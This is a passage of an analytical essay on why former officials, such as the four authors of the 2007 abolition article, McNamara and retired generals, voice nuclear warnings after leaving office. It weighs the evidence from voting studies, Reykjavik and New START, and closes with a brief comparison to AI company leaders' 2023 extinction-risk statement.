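Half of the officials waited 14 years or more before speaking. The last four spoke on the same day, in a joint article, although they had left office as much as twenty years apart. If they had spoken because they were free to, their waits should have been similar in length and ended on different dates. The shared date fits better with a response to changes in the world, and North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon three months before the article appeared. However, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article came out of a single conference and the four signatures count as one event. The date may partly be explained by somebody having organised that conference.

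How long officials waited also depends on which statement we count. Kissinger voiced his doubts about America's nuclear protection of Europe only two years after leaving office. Nunn had worked on the problem of loose Soviet weapons as a senator, and by 2001, four years after leaving, he had helped found the Nuclear Threat Initiative to work on such dangers. Both men spoke fairly quickly about concerns they had held in office, but took much longer to call for abolishing nuclear weapons, which neither is known to have favoured while in office. This is roughly what we would expect if leaving freed them to voice their old opinions and they formed the new ones later.

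A later change of mind explains Kissinger and two former defence secretaries, Melvin Laird and Frank Carlucci, much better than a lifted penalty does. All three opposed ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests when the Senate considered it in 1999. By January 2008 they all seemed to support it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Eliminators*. Someone who believes in the freedom explanation could reply that officials aren't free on the day they leave. Kissinger was 53 in January 1977 and could reasonably hope for another post, so perhaps he became free only when he stopped hoping. But by 1999 he was 76, and Laird and Carlucci had been out of office for 26 and 10 years, so all three were already free to favour the treaty when they opposed it.

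Guilt and concern for reputation are harder to test. The four men of 2007 were between 68 and 86, old enough to be thinking about how people would remember them, but anyone who left high office decades ago is likely to be old. The content of their writing is more useful evidence. Perry mostly criticises decisions that others took after he left, and describes his own years as secretary as a time of progress. People who feel guilty don't usually write this way, but someone protecting his reputation might. An official who says the world has changed may be right, but this explanation also protects his reputation particularly well, because he can call for abolition without admitting that the weapons he helped build were a mistake.

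### McNamara at the World Bank

McNamara's wait is much shorter if it is counted from when he left the World Bank rather than the Pentagon. He became the Bank's president in April 1968, a few weeks after leaving the Pentagon, and stayed until June 1981. The Bank's charter forbids its officers to interfere in the political affairs of member states, which included the NATO countries. The United States was the largest shareholder. If McNamara had urged NATO to give up the first use of nuclear weapons while he was president, he would have been attacking the defence policy of the governments that funded the Bank.

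So McNamara may have been under a second constraint for 13 of the 14 years he waited. Counted from 1981, his wait was less than a year, as the freedom explanation predicts. That explanation also fits his claim that he had opposed first use since the 1960s.

However, McNamara chose his job at the World Bank, and he could have left it if he thought the danger urgent. A bigger problem is that the job doesn't explain why his co-authors signed the same proposal in the same month. McGeorge Bundy had left the White House in 1966, George Kennan had been out of government even longer, and neither had spent the 1970s at the World Bank. In 1982 the United States was preparing to place new missiles in Europe, and a large movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. Events like these can explain why all four authors wrote then, but the end of McNamara's term explains only why he could join them.

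We can reasonably measure how long an official waited to speak from the end of their last constraint, but only if we decide beforehand what counts as a constraint. Almost every retired official has some later job, board seat or hope of returning to office that could count. If we look for the constraint after learning when the official spoke, we will usually find one that ended shortly before, so the freedom explanation will seem to fit almost every case.

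### Counting the people who stayed silent

McNamara, Butler and the four men who wrote the 2007 article are in the table because they spoke, so they can't show how common it is for former officials to speak. Measuring that requires a list of everyone who held similar jobs. In January 2008, when the four men published a second article, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made such a list for three top American national security posts. It reported that 17 people who had held those posts had endorsed eliminating nuclear weapons, almost 70 percent of those who were alive and not serving in the administration.

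| Former post | Endorsed | Share | Did not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | 7 | 88% | Alexander Haig |
| National security adviser | 7 | 70% | Brent Scowcroft, William P. Clark, John Poindexter |
| Defence secretary | 5 | 62% | James Schlesinger, Harold Brown, Donald Rumsfeld |

The endorsements in the table add up to more than 17 because some people held two of the posts. With 17 endorsers and seven hold-outs, the share endorsing would be 71 percent, so the published figure is slightly off. Republicans made up 53 percent of the endorsers and Democrats 47 percent.

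Most of the people who had held these posts endorsed the goal, so the pattern at this level does not come from just a few outspoken retirees. But endorsing the goal took little effort, since a former official could do it and never mention the subject again. They gave what the Center called "general support" to a project that others had started, and they accepted that abolition might take a long time.

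The count also doesn't show how many of the 17 had changed their minds. The Center says all of them favoured building and deploying thousands of nuclear weapons while in office. But Shultz did so while serving a president who wanted to abolish them, so an official could support deployment and still hope for abolition. The list leaves out Dick Cheney and Condoleezza Rice because they were still in office, so it offers no comparison with serving officials. The Center was also not neutral, since it welcomed the "political space" that the endorsements would open for a more progressive policy.

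Haig, Brown and Scowcroft had been out of office for years and were as free as Kissinger to say what they thought, but they didn't endorse abolition. Freedom to speak lets former officials disagree with one another, so it can't explain why most of these 24 people endorsed abolition.

### How a few voices can sound like everyone

No comparable count exists below cabinet level, and a few people can create a strong impression. Suppose a country has 400 retired senior officers. Twelve think its nuclear policy is reckless, and each gives interviews or writes articles about it 25 times a year. Another 48 support the policy and write one article each. The other 340 say nothing.

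A newspaper reader would find 348 pieces by retired officers, 300 of them (86 percent) warnings. Yet only 20 percent of the officers who speak are worried, and only 3 percent of all the retired officers are known to be worried.

Suppose the country also has 100 serving officers. Three of them are just as worried, the same 3 percent as among the retired officers, but their jobs prevent them from saying so. Nobody in the country has changed their mind, but the reader sees hundreds of warnings from retired officers and none from serving ones, and concludes that officers discover the danger when they retire. Newspapers could strengthen this impression, because a retired general who fears nuclear war is more newsworthy than one who doesn't.

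*Where Have You Gone, Smedley Butler?* says the United States had about 900 serving generals and admirals in 2020, with scores retiring every year. If 60 retire each year and live another 20 years, about 1,200 retired American generals and admirals are alive at any time. The 1996 appeal to abolish nuclear weapons had 61 signatories from 17 countries. Even if all of them had been American, they would have been about 5 percent of that group.

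Danny Sjursen, a retired Army major, claimed that no retired general or admiral had genuinely and publicly opposed the post-2001 wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. That is too strong, because Gregory Newbold, a Marine lieutenant general who retired in 2002, wrote in *Time* in 2006 that he regretted not challenging the plan to invade Iraq more openly. But the best-known military critics had retired as colonels or lieutenant colonels, and Sjursen, who says he knows nearly all the retired military critics personally, is probably right that there are few of them.

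Sjursen's explanation starts with promotions, long before retirement. Boards of senior officers choose which colonels become generals, and they tend to pick people whose careers resemble their own. Earlier boards had twice passed over Colonel H. R. McMaster. In 2007 General David Petraeus, who was commanding American forces in Iraq, had to come home to chair a board so that McMaster would get his first star. Sjursen doubts that a real dissenter has much chance if even an ally of the most celebrated general of the time needed that much help.

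On this account, most retired generals say nothing because they have no objection, so being free to speak makes no difference to them. The officers who might have objected left as colonels, which leaves the generals as a group selected for agreement. Any general who does speak out is therefore unusual and a poor guide to what the others think.

Sjursen contrasts them with Smedley Butler, a Marine major general who retired in 1931 and then denounced the American interventions he had fought in. Butler said he "never had a thought of my own until I left the service", because his mind had been in suspended animation while he obeyed orders. Taken literally, this means that leaving the Marines changed his mind, by giving him the time and the need to think for himself, rather than freeing him to say what he already thought. Butler was probably exaggerating, since Sjursen reports that he had shown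 early signs of scepticism about some of the campaigns.

### Politicians in their last term

An official who retires loses power and escapes the penalties for speaking at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either. Politicians in their last term offer a better test, because a member of Congress who is about to retire can still vote on laws but no longer has to please voters. If fear of voters had been making members hide their opinions, their votes should change in their last term.

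In *Time Series Evidence on Shirking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Lott and Bronars (1993) followed House members' votes from 1975 to 1990 and found that individual members voted in much the same way year after year, with no economically significant change in their last term. The largest changes in voting came from members who then lost their seats, which suggests that voters punish such changes.

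This stability may mean that politicians don't make the effort to change, or that voters, as Bronars (1997) puts it, sort politicians successfully by electing people who already share their views. A member who agrees with the district has been voting sincerely all along and has nothing to reveal at the end. The same could be true of officials. A defence secretary who was picked because he believes in deterrence doesn't need the president to threaten him into defending it.

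In 2000, Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders used a new design and found the opposite, that departing House members did shift their positions. But voting scores from different Congresses are hard to compare because each Congress votes on different bills. Carson, Crespin and colleagues allowed for differences between Congresses in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (2004), and the result disappeared.

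Rothenberg and Sanders replied that the effect remained when those differences were handled properly, and they combined all departing members into one group. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins separated them again in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux*, using 998 observations from the early and mid-1990s. Retiring members shifted by an extra 0.017 on a scale from −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative), too little to rule out chance. Members running for statewide office shifted by 0.028, which passed the paper's statistical test. They were leaving the House but had a new, larger electorate to please, so their shift is hardly evidence that leaving freed them.

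A more recent study by Schönenberger did find an effect. After a November election, the old Congress continues to meet until January, so members who have just lost vote alongside members who have just won. Schönenberger compared members who narrowly lost with members of the same party who narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close races, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. The losers moved about 0.1 towards the extremes on the same scale, with Democrats becoming more liberal and Republicans more conservative. The shift was larger among members who had good reason to expect defeat. This makes anger at losing a less likely explanation, because anger should be stronger among members surprised by their defeat.

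Freedom therefore changes how some politicians vote, at least those who had been moderating their views to survive in close districts, but only by about a twentieth of the length of the scale. If officials are at all similar, freedom might make a cautious supporter of arms control bolder, but it would not easily turn a defender of deterrence into an abolitionist.

### What governors do when they can't run again

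Many American states limit how long a governor can serve, which lets researchers compare governors who can seek another term with those who can't. Besley and Case, in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, found that a final term affected taxes, spending, minimum wages and workers' compensation rules. Between 1950 and 1986, taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again. When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, however, the effect gradually vanished.

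Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. In the early years, most of these governors were limited to one term, while later ones could usually serve two. Governors in a second term have less reason to make an effort, but they have more experience, and re-election has weeded out some of the incompetent ones. The weaker incentive and the greater competence can cancel out.

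Alt and his colleagues compared governors in the same term, some of whom could run again and some of whom couldn't. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. This suggests that governors work harder for voters when they need their votes, but it is weak evidence about whether they were hiding an opinion.

Environmental spending provides a better test of hidden opinions. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) assumed that most voters don't choose a governor for his environmental policy, but a few care about little else. A governor who privately disagrees with those few may give them what they want to win a close election. In his last term he can do what he prefers. List and Sturm compared spending in years when a state's governor could and could not run again, using 1,448 annual observations from 1970 to 2000.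 They classed the eight states with the highest membership of three environmental groups as "green" and the others as "brown".

Where elections were competitive, governors who could not run again spent about 9 percent more on the environment in brown states and about 20 percent less in green ones. The difference disappeared for governors who had won their last election with roughly 65 to 70 percent of the vote and needed few extra supporters. The figure for green states is less certain because it shrinks when the definition of green includes more states.

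This looks like preference falsification through budgets. Governors in both kinds of state had apparently been hiding what they wanted. Freedom made some of them more protective of the environment and others less. Spending rose by only about 3 percent on average across all the states, so the average alone would not have shown most of the change.

If officials speak after leaving because they are free to, they should voice whichever opinions they would have been punished for expressing in office. A nuclear command punishes doubts about nuclear weapons, so some of its retirees should voice doubts they already had while serving. Retired officials from a government committed to disarmament should include some who admit that they always wanted the bomb. If retirees from both became more alarmed about nuclear war, freedom to speak would be a poor explanation.

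Matsusaka (2025) gives reason to doubt that electoral pressure changes officials' behavior much. He examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in 10 states and found that the votes matched majority opinion in the legislator's district 66 percent of the time. The legislators' own ideology explained most of their votes, and neither term limits nor competitive elections reliably predicted how closely they followed their constituents. If legislators mostly vote according to their own views while they still face reelection, they have little to reveal after leaving office.

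Votes are an imperfect substitute for warnings. Legislators vote only on what someone else has put on the agenda, so a member who is deeply worried about keeping missiles on alert may never get a vote on it. Most of these studies also reduce a voting record to a single position between left and right, which might not reflect a sudden fear of nuclear war. Because a speech doesn't commit the speaker to a policy, freedom might affect what people say more than how they vote. Generals also have to worry about superiors and secrecy law, which matter little to most legislators. The studies are good evidence that losing one kind of penalty seldom transforms a politician, but they can't be used to estimate how many generals are keeping their concerns to themselves.

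### New incentives after office

The dissertation *Horizon problems in Congress?* argues that departing members still have reasons to behave well, because future employers punish those who exploit their last months in office and constituents resent it. It tests this idea on six kinds of behaviour, including missed votes, foreign travel and bad cheques at the House's own bank, and reports strong evidence that these concerns restrain members.

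Senior officers often work for defence companies after they retire. Ulrich (2015), in *"Cashing In" Stars*, cites CREW's finding that 76 of the 108 three- and four-star generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011 went to work for defence contractors, as employees or paid consultants. General James Cartwright, who retired in 2011, joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon for $85,000 a year, plus stock options and a fee for each appearance. General Anthony Zinni made $946,000 in one year at another contractor.

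Jobs at companies that sell weapons to the Pentagon don't forbid retired generals to criticise nuclear policy. But the companies pay them largely for their Pentagon contacts, and a general who attacks the Pentagon's plans may lose those contacts. Companies may also start recruiting officers well before they retire, according to *Boston Globe* reporting that Ulrich cites, which would add to the pressure on serving officers that Astore described.

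People with board seats can still speak out, as Cartwright did. In May 2012, less than a year after retiring, he chaired a commission for the abolition campaign Global Zero that proposed cutting the American arsenal to 900 weapons. We also can't assume that contractors' money changes opinions, because a general who believes in a large arsenal will be happier working for a company that helps build it, and would probably have stayed quiet about abolition anyway.

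Think tanks give former officials a salary, an audience or a place to write, but all 45 that Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed have funders with a stake in nuclear deterrence. Their paper, *No such thing as a free donation?*, also drew on interviews and concluded that such funding affects intellectual freedom. Most of the analysts they interviewed admitted to censoring themselves, by softening an argument or avoiding a topic that might offend a funder. One said a major funder had intervened to get a project cancelled. A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said the firm gave money partly in the hope that think tanks would hesitate before saying anything harmful to it.

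The survey has a serious gap because most think tanks don't disclose how much each donor gives, and some received only a small part of their budget this way. Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the largest effect by deciding which institutes and questions get money. A former official could therefore get many invitations to discuss modernising nuclear weapons and few to discuss abolishing them. Perry has worked with the Ploughshares Fund and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which support efforts to reduce nuclear dangers, but Egeland and Pelopidas describe the funding for abolition as minuscule by comparison.

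Publishers reward candour, and a former defence secretary who feared the end of the world will find readers more easily than one who reports that the policy was sound and the meetings went well. This gives retired officials a reason to speak, and one more reason to exaggerate their old doubts. Some officials turn the money down. George Marshall, who led the US Army during the Second World War and later served as secretary of state and of defence, refused seats on company boards and generous offers for his memoirs.

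## Do warnings from people in office achieve more than warnings from people who have left?

Some leaders do warn of catastrophic risks while in office. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons when they discussed abolishing them in 1986. Nelson Mandela and Barack Obama also called for abolition as presidents, and George W. Bush warned of a pandemic fourteen years before Covid-19. Their results varied widely, partly because they had very different amounts of power over the dangers they described.

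### Reykjavik, 1986

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that the world abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated this as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). That October they met for two days in Reykjavik. They disagreed mainly about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that would have been partly based in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences.

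The US State Department's *Cold War* (1986) contains the American notes of the last session, which include both offers. Gorbachev wanted each country to halve its strategic (long-range) weapons by the end of 1991 and eliminate the rest by the end of 1996. For those ten years, neither country would leave the ABM Treaty, and both would test space defences only in laboratories. Reagan accepted the two stages, but in the second he offered to eliminate only ballistic missiles, so both countries could have kept their bombers. He also wanted to carry out any testing the treaty allowed and be free to deploy space defences after ten years. The two governments disagreed about what testing the treaty allowed.

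They soon settled the question of bombers. Reagan said his side had misunderstood what the Soviets wanted and that he was ready to include all the nuclear weapons he could. Blanton and Savranskaya write in *Reykjavik* that the two leaders agreed to eliminate every nuclear device by 1996, including battlefield weapons. Reagan pictured them returning to Iceland as old men, each bringing his country's last missile, and giving "a tremendous party for the whole world".

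The talks ended because Reagan and Gorbachev couldn't agree on whether to confine testing of the missile shield to the laboratory. Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour, and Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that the shield probably wouldn't work and would be cheap to defeat with decoys. But he said people would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space, and Reagan had promised Americans that he would not give up the programme. Their power let them make these offers, but it also gave each of them a public and a military he had to satisfy.

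An agreement signed at Reykjavik would still have needed the Senate's approval. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, and nobody had worked out how to check that a country had kept none. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, compared the news from Reykjavik to an earthquake beneath her feet. On 30 October Gorbachev dropped his demand that tests be confined to the laboratory and asked only that they stay out of space. When his foreign minister took this to Vienna the following week, the Americans declined to discuss it and withdrew their offer to eliminate ballistic missiles. Blanton and Savranskaya conclude that Reagan was the only person in Washington serious about giving up deterrence by mutual destruction.

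Some of the bargaining at Reykjavik survived in later treaties. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 they signed START I, which cut their long-range weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) credits Reykjavik with opening the way to START I, although the leaders signed nothing there. Gorbachev had made large concessions, including agreeing to give up half of the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, and negotiators could start from those. A retired Soviet leader could only have recommended such cuts.

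### Mandela and Bush

Mandela had no nuclear weapons to bargain with when he addressed the United Nations General Assembly in September 1998. South Africa had built six, but F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them before Mandela became president. That history gave him some standing to ask of the nuclear powers, in a passage that The Elders quote, "why do they need them anyway?" He thought the only explanations were Cold War inertia and an attachment to the threat of brute force.

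South Africa and several other countries without nuclear weapons sponsored a resolution that year calling for faster disarmament. The General Assembly adopted it in December, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. In 2000 those four countries and China gave the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals that Mandela's government and its partners had pressed for. They set no date, and all five still have nuclear weapons. Mandela was a serving president, but on this subject he could do little more than a retired one, because he had only persuasion and his country's one vote.

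Bush, by contrast, could ask Congress for money. In the summer of 2005 he read a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic, while a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia. That November he said at the National Institutes of Health that it would be too late to prepare once a pandemic appeared, and he requested $7.1 billion for vaccines, antiviral drugs and plans for an outbreak. Congress provided $3.8 billion the next month and more in 2006. It also created the biomedical research agency that Rick Bright later ran, which helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines.

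Other parts of the programme decayed. The government handed out much of its stock of protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it. The plan also dealt mainly with influenza, as Britain's did. Still, the president became worried in the summer and had a budget by Christmas, and the agency continued after he left office. The plan met little of the resistance that Reagan faced, perhaps because preparing for a disease doesn't require an adversary's agreement or threaten anyone's weapons.

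### The 2007 article and the Prague speech

George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn no longer held office when they called for a world without nuclear weapons in January 2007. Scoblic (2008), in *Disarmament Redux*, reported that they drew a significant response, whereas earlier appeals, such as Paul Nitze's in 1999, had mostly been ignored. He noted that both parties respected the four men, and that disarmament had rarely come up in polite conversation in Washington before they wrote.

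President Bush did not adopt their goal in the two years he had left. Obama adopted it in a speech in Prague in April 2009, less than three months after taking office. He committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, though he added that it might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep an effective arsenal until it did. He promised a new treaty with Russia, ratification of the ban on nuclear tests, and a summit on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

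More than 50 national leaders came to the Nuclear Security Summit, according to Perry's account for the Luxembourg Forum. In April 2010 Obama signed New START, a treaty with Russia that allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. He then needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate never voted on the test ban during his presidency.

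Perry writes that Obama "ran into a buzz saw" in the Senate. Republicans supplied the votes after Obama agreed to modernise American nuclear weapons, which Perry expected to cost more than $1 trillion over 30 years. Perry thought this was too much to concede. A second treaty was supposed to make much deeper cuts, but Perry says that Obama then stopped pursuing his Prague agenda and the four men halted their joint efforts. They published another joint article in 2013, so their efforts ended more gradually than Perry suggests.

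Perry then started a project to educate the public. He has asked for smaller changes, such as ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding the launch of land-based missiles on warning of an attack. In 2020 he wrote that he was often frustrated at being a "prophet of doom" and that nobody was seriously debating even his modest proposals.

### Influence or coincidence?

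Cortright thinks the four men "undoubtedly" helped to bring about New START. The order of events makes this plausible, but other facts suggest that Obama would have sought a treaty anyway. START I was due to expire in December 2009, so any president who wanted to keep limits on Russian weapons needed a replacement. Obama had also been interested in nuclear arms control for years. As a student in 1983, he wrote about the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, and as a senator in 2005, he visited a Russian base where workers were destroying missiles under the Nunn-Lugar programme. Nunn had co-written the law behind that programme while in office, so if he influenced Obama, he may have done so before the article.

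The article probably made more difference to what Obama felt able to say. Presidents had signed arms treaties for decades without promising abolition, and a young Democrat who promised it risked looking naive, but he could now cite Kissinger's support. The same article had been available to Bush, though, so it seems to have helped mainly because Obama already wanted to act.

The four may also have helped with the Senate vote. New START passed by 71 to 26 in December 2010 with 13 Republicans in favour, and it needed at least seven of their votes. Three weeks earlier, Kissinger, Shultz and three other former Republican secretaries of state had publicly supported ratification. We can't tell how many senators voted yes because of them and how many because they wanted the money for weapons. The two causes overlap, because in January 2010 the four had themselves called for more investment in the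 nuclear weapons laboratories, which became part of the bargain. The bargain also covered modernising missiles, submarines and bombers, which went well beyond what they had called for.

### The end of New START

New START took effect in February 2011, and President Joe Biden extended it for five years in 2021. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. This stopped the exchange of data, though the United States found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left the two countries' strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

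The Federation estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers fully, though it considers that highly unlikely. The United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. It could also add 400 to 500 to its submarines, which is more realistic than loading them to the maximum. Some of the work would take years.

The modernisation programme has therefore outlasted the treaty Obama accepted it for. *Speaking Out on the Insanity of Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes and Kuznick, 2026) puts its cost at nearly $2 trillion. Some of that spending would have happened without the bargain, since old submarines and missiles wear out. But if Perry was right about the price in 2010, the bargain looks worse now.

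The day after New START expired, Hughes and Kuznick praised McNamara, Perry and Nunn but wanted people in office to reach the same conclusion "while they can do something about it". They complained that only one of the 100 senators, Ed Markey, had publicly urged Trump to accept Putin's offer. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) records that Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative John Garamendi did join Markey on the eve of the expiry to call for a replacement treaty and new negotiations. None of the three could extend New START, because that decision belonged to the president.

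Thomas DiNanno, Trump's under secretary of state for arms control, defended letting the treaty lapse by arguing that a treaty with only one nuclear power made no sense when the United States faced several (RFE/RL, 2026). But China refuses to join talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Insisting on a three-way treaty may therefore result in no treaty, and Trump could have accepted Putin's offer while he tried to persuade China.

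Presidents Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that their goals were not ambitious.

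These three men warned of nuclear war while in office, and few people have ever had more power to reduce the danger. But Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that their countries had already joined Britain and France in a stronger statement in January 2022, which included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The Shenzhen declaration gives officials little more than an instruction to keep talking, whereas the leaders at Reykjavik had discussed which weapons to destroy and by what year, so their negotiators had specific proposals to work on afterwards.

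### Reasons to believe a former official

A retired official no longer has to defend the government's policy, which is a good reason to trust what he says about it. But he also has nothing to lose by giving a warning, which makes his sincerity harder to judge. A serving general who calls the alert system dangerous may lose his command, so he probably means it. A retired general who says the same might be just as sincere, or he might enjoy the attention. Griffiths and Simon, in *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is*, used a similar idea to study why retired generals and admirals endorse presidential candidates. They compared endorsements with donations, which cost more and attract less attention.

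Former officials know things that outside critics don't, but their knowledge goes out of date. Lee Butler could describe the war plan because he had read all of it. In 2020, when retired officers signed a letter supporting Trump's re-election, Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired colonel, compared them in Responsible Statecraft to silent film actors complaining about sound. The comparison is fairer for details such as a count of targets from 1994, which is little help in understanding today's plan. It is less fair for problems that haven't changed, such as presidents having only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real.

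A warning deserves more suspicion when it flatters the official's own record and less when it comes from someone unexpected. Kissinger's support for abolishing nuclear weapons was more informative than a lifelong campaigner's would have been, because he had once argued for the bomb.

When a serving leader warns of a danger, listeners also learn what the government may do about it. A retired official, however honest and well informed, can't give them that information.

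### Experiments with retired officers

Researchers have tested how much retired officers influence the public, mostly during elections. In one test, described in Good Authority, Jim Golby and Peter Feaver asked a control group of about 850 Americans in October 2020 whom they would vote for. Four other groups of similar size answered after reading that either Joe Biden or Donald Trump had the support of most members of the military or of most retired admirals and generals. Each group read a different combination. None of the four groups' answers differed from the control group's by more than chance could explain.

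Independents, about 12 percent of the sample, were the exception. Their support for Biden was nearly 10 points higher when they read that the military preferred him, and the same thing had happened with Obama in a 2012 version of the experiment. Golby and Feaver think the news influenced them because it was surprising. That would fit Kissinger's case, but each group contained only about 100 independents, so a 10-point difference in a single survey could easily be chance. Finding the effect twice makes it more believable. Even if it is real, a 10-point gain among 12 percent of voters adds only about 1 point overall.

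Active and retired officers had roughly the same effect, perhaps because many people don't distinguish between them. In related surveys, nearly 60 percent of respondents either hadn't heard of the retired generals Jim Mattis and David Petraeus or didn't know whether they had retired. About 60 percent also thought retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely matched those of serving troops. If people don't make the distinction, retirement may affect what a general is willing to say more than how the public responds to it.

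In *Danger Close*, Robinson (2018) tested policy advice as well as elections. More than 1,000 people read a short biography of a retired senior officer. In one version he had done non-partisan research since retiring, and in another he had endorsed candidates and commented on partisan television. Respondents from the opposing party found the partisan officer considerably less credible, while those from his own party found him slightly more so. Robinson then told respondents that the officer favoured a pre-emptive strike on North Korea's nuclear programme. Support for the strike was significantly lower when the partisan officer recommended it than when the non-partisan officer did.

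*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and found that senior officers can slightly shift public attitudes under certain conditions. The lesson for a retired general who wants to warn about nuclear war is to stay out of election campaigns.

None of these experiments compared a serving official's warning of a catastrophe with a former official's. They also measured public opinion, whereas the four men of 2007 mainly needed to reach a president, his advisers and a few dozen senators. An article can influence those people without changing public opinion.

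### Objections to the 2007 article

Harold Brown, one of the former defence secretaries who did not endorse abolition, and John Deutch, a former CIA director, answered the four men in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2007. They argued that countries seek nuclear weapons for their own security, so an American promise to disarm one day would not change their minds. They also feared that the goal of abolition would get in the way of practical steps.

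North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon seven weeks after the Prague speech, which supports the first point. But the four did not expect governments like North Korea's to follow America's example. They hoped that visible progress would persuade other countries to support inspections and penalties. Most of their article was a list of practical steps, and a reader could support a test ban or longer warning times without believing in abolition.

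Christopher Ford, who oversaw non-proliferation at the State Department in Trump's first term, doubts that campaigning reduces arsenals at all. The American stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads at the end of the cold war to 3,750 in 2020. In *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), Ford argues that better relations with Moscow made the cuts possible, and that the cuts did not improve relations. In his view, the four men wrote at a hopeful moment, and their hopes faded as Russia and China became more hostile.

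The Reykjavik records partly support him. Gorbachev told his aides that the Soviet Union would lose another arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities, a reason unrelated to American protesters. But the records also suggest that negotiations can improve relations. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev thought that Gorbachev came to trust Reagan at Reykjavik, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed a year later, before the cold war ended.

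Ford also objects that anti-nuclear campaigns put pressure on elected governments and hardly any on dictators, so they can weaken the democracies. Soviet leaders encouraged such campaigns in the West, and Ford counts President Carter's cancellation of the neutron bomb as one of their successes. This objection is serious for Nitze, who said the United States could safely disarm alone. It is weaker against the four men, who wanted every nuclear power to disarm together. Their pressure still fell mostly on Washington, but they wanted Washington to negotiate.

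### Objections to retired officers who campaign

In June 2020 several retired generals condemned Trump for threatening to use troops against people protesting the police killing of George Floyd. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general who teaches law at Duke, criticised them in Duke University's *General dissent*. He thought their words could confuse troops in the middle of a delicate operation. None of the critics had commanded soldiers in serious civil disorder inside the United States, and the one living general who had done so took the opposite view. Dunlap also asked whether any of them hoped to gain from a change of president.

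Other critics worry about the effect on the armed forces. The legal study *Generals & General Elections* calls retired officers' endorsements of candidates a clear danger to civilian control. Golby and Feaver have some evidence of harm. When they told Democrats that the military was behaving like Republicans, the share who rated it competent, honest and ethical fell by 10 to 16 points. Republicans reacted much the same way when told it was behaving like Democrats. A president who expects generals to campaign against him after they retire may also choose them for loyalty. Richard Kohn feared the same result if officers resigned in protest.

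Risa Brooks and Michael Robinson, whose essay Dunlap was answering, thought the generals faced a real conflict between defending the spirit of the Constitution and staying out of politics. Robinson has also argued that keeping decades of expertise out of policy debates would not benefit the public. Dunlap does not want to silence retired officers either, but he wants people to examine their claims, timing, expertise and interests as they would any other commentator's.

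Butler does well by those standards. When he called for abolition in 1996, he was not interfering with an operation, he knew more about the war plan than almost anyone, and he was criticising a policy that presidents of both parties had followed. Shultz, Kissinger, Perry and Nunn all held their posts as civilians, so the objection about military prestige doesn't apply to them, but Dunlap's questions about interests still do. Dunlap recalls a 2018 letter opposing cuts to foreign aid, in which about 150 retired generals and admirals listed their old commands but not their current employers.

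## Does the same pattern appear in AI?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies were building some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and few people had more say over whether that work continued. Lee Butler signed nothing comparable while he commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles. The usual complaint that officials warn of catastrophe only after leaving power therefore doesn't fit the leaders of AI companies very well, although they kept building AI after their warning.

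Companies and governments share power over frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Companies decide which systems to train and when to release them, and governments can test, regulate or ban them, though most have barely begun. A researcher who owns shares in her employer also faces different pressures than a minister does.

### Leaving in order to speak

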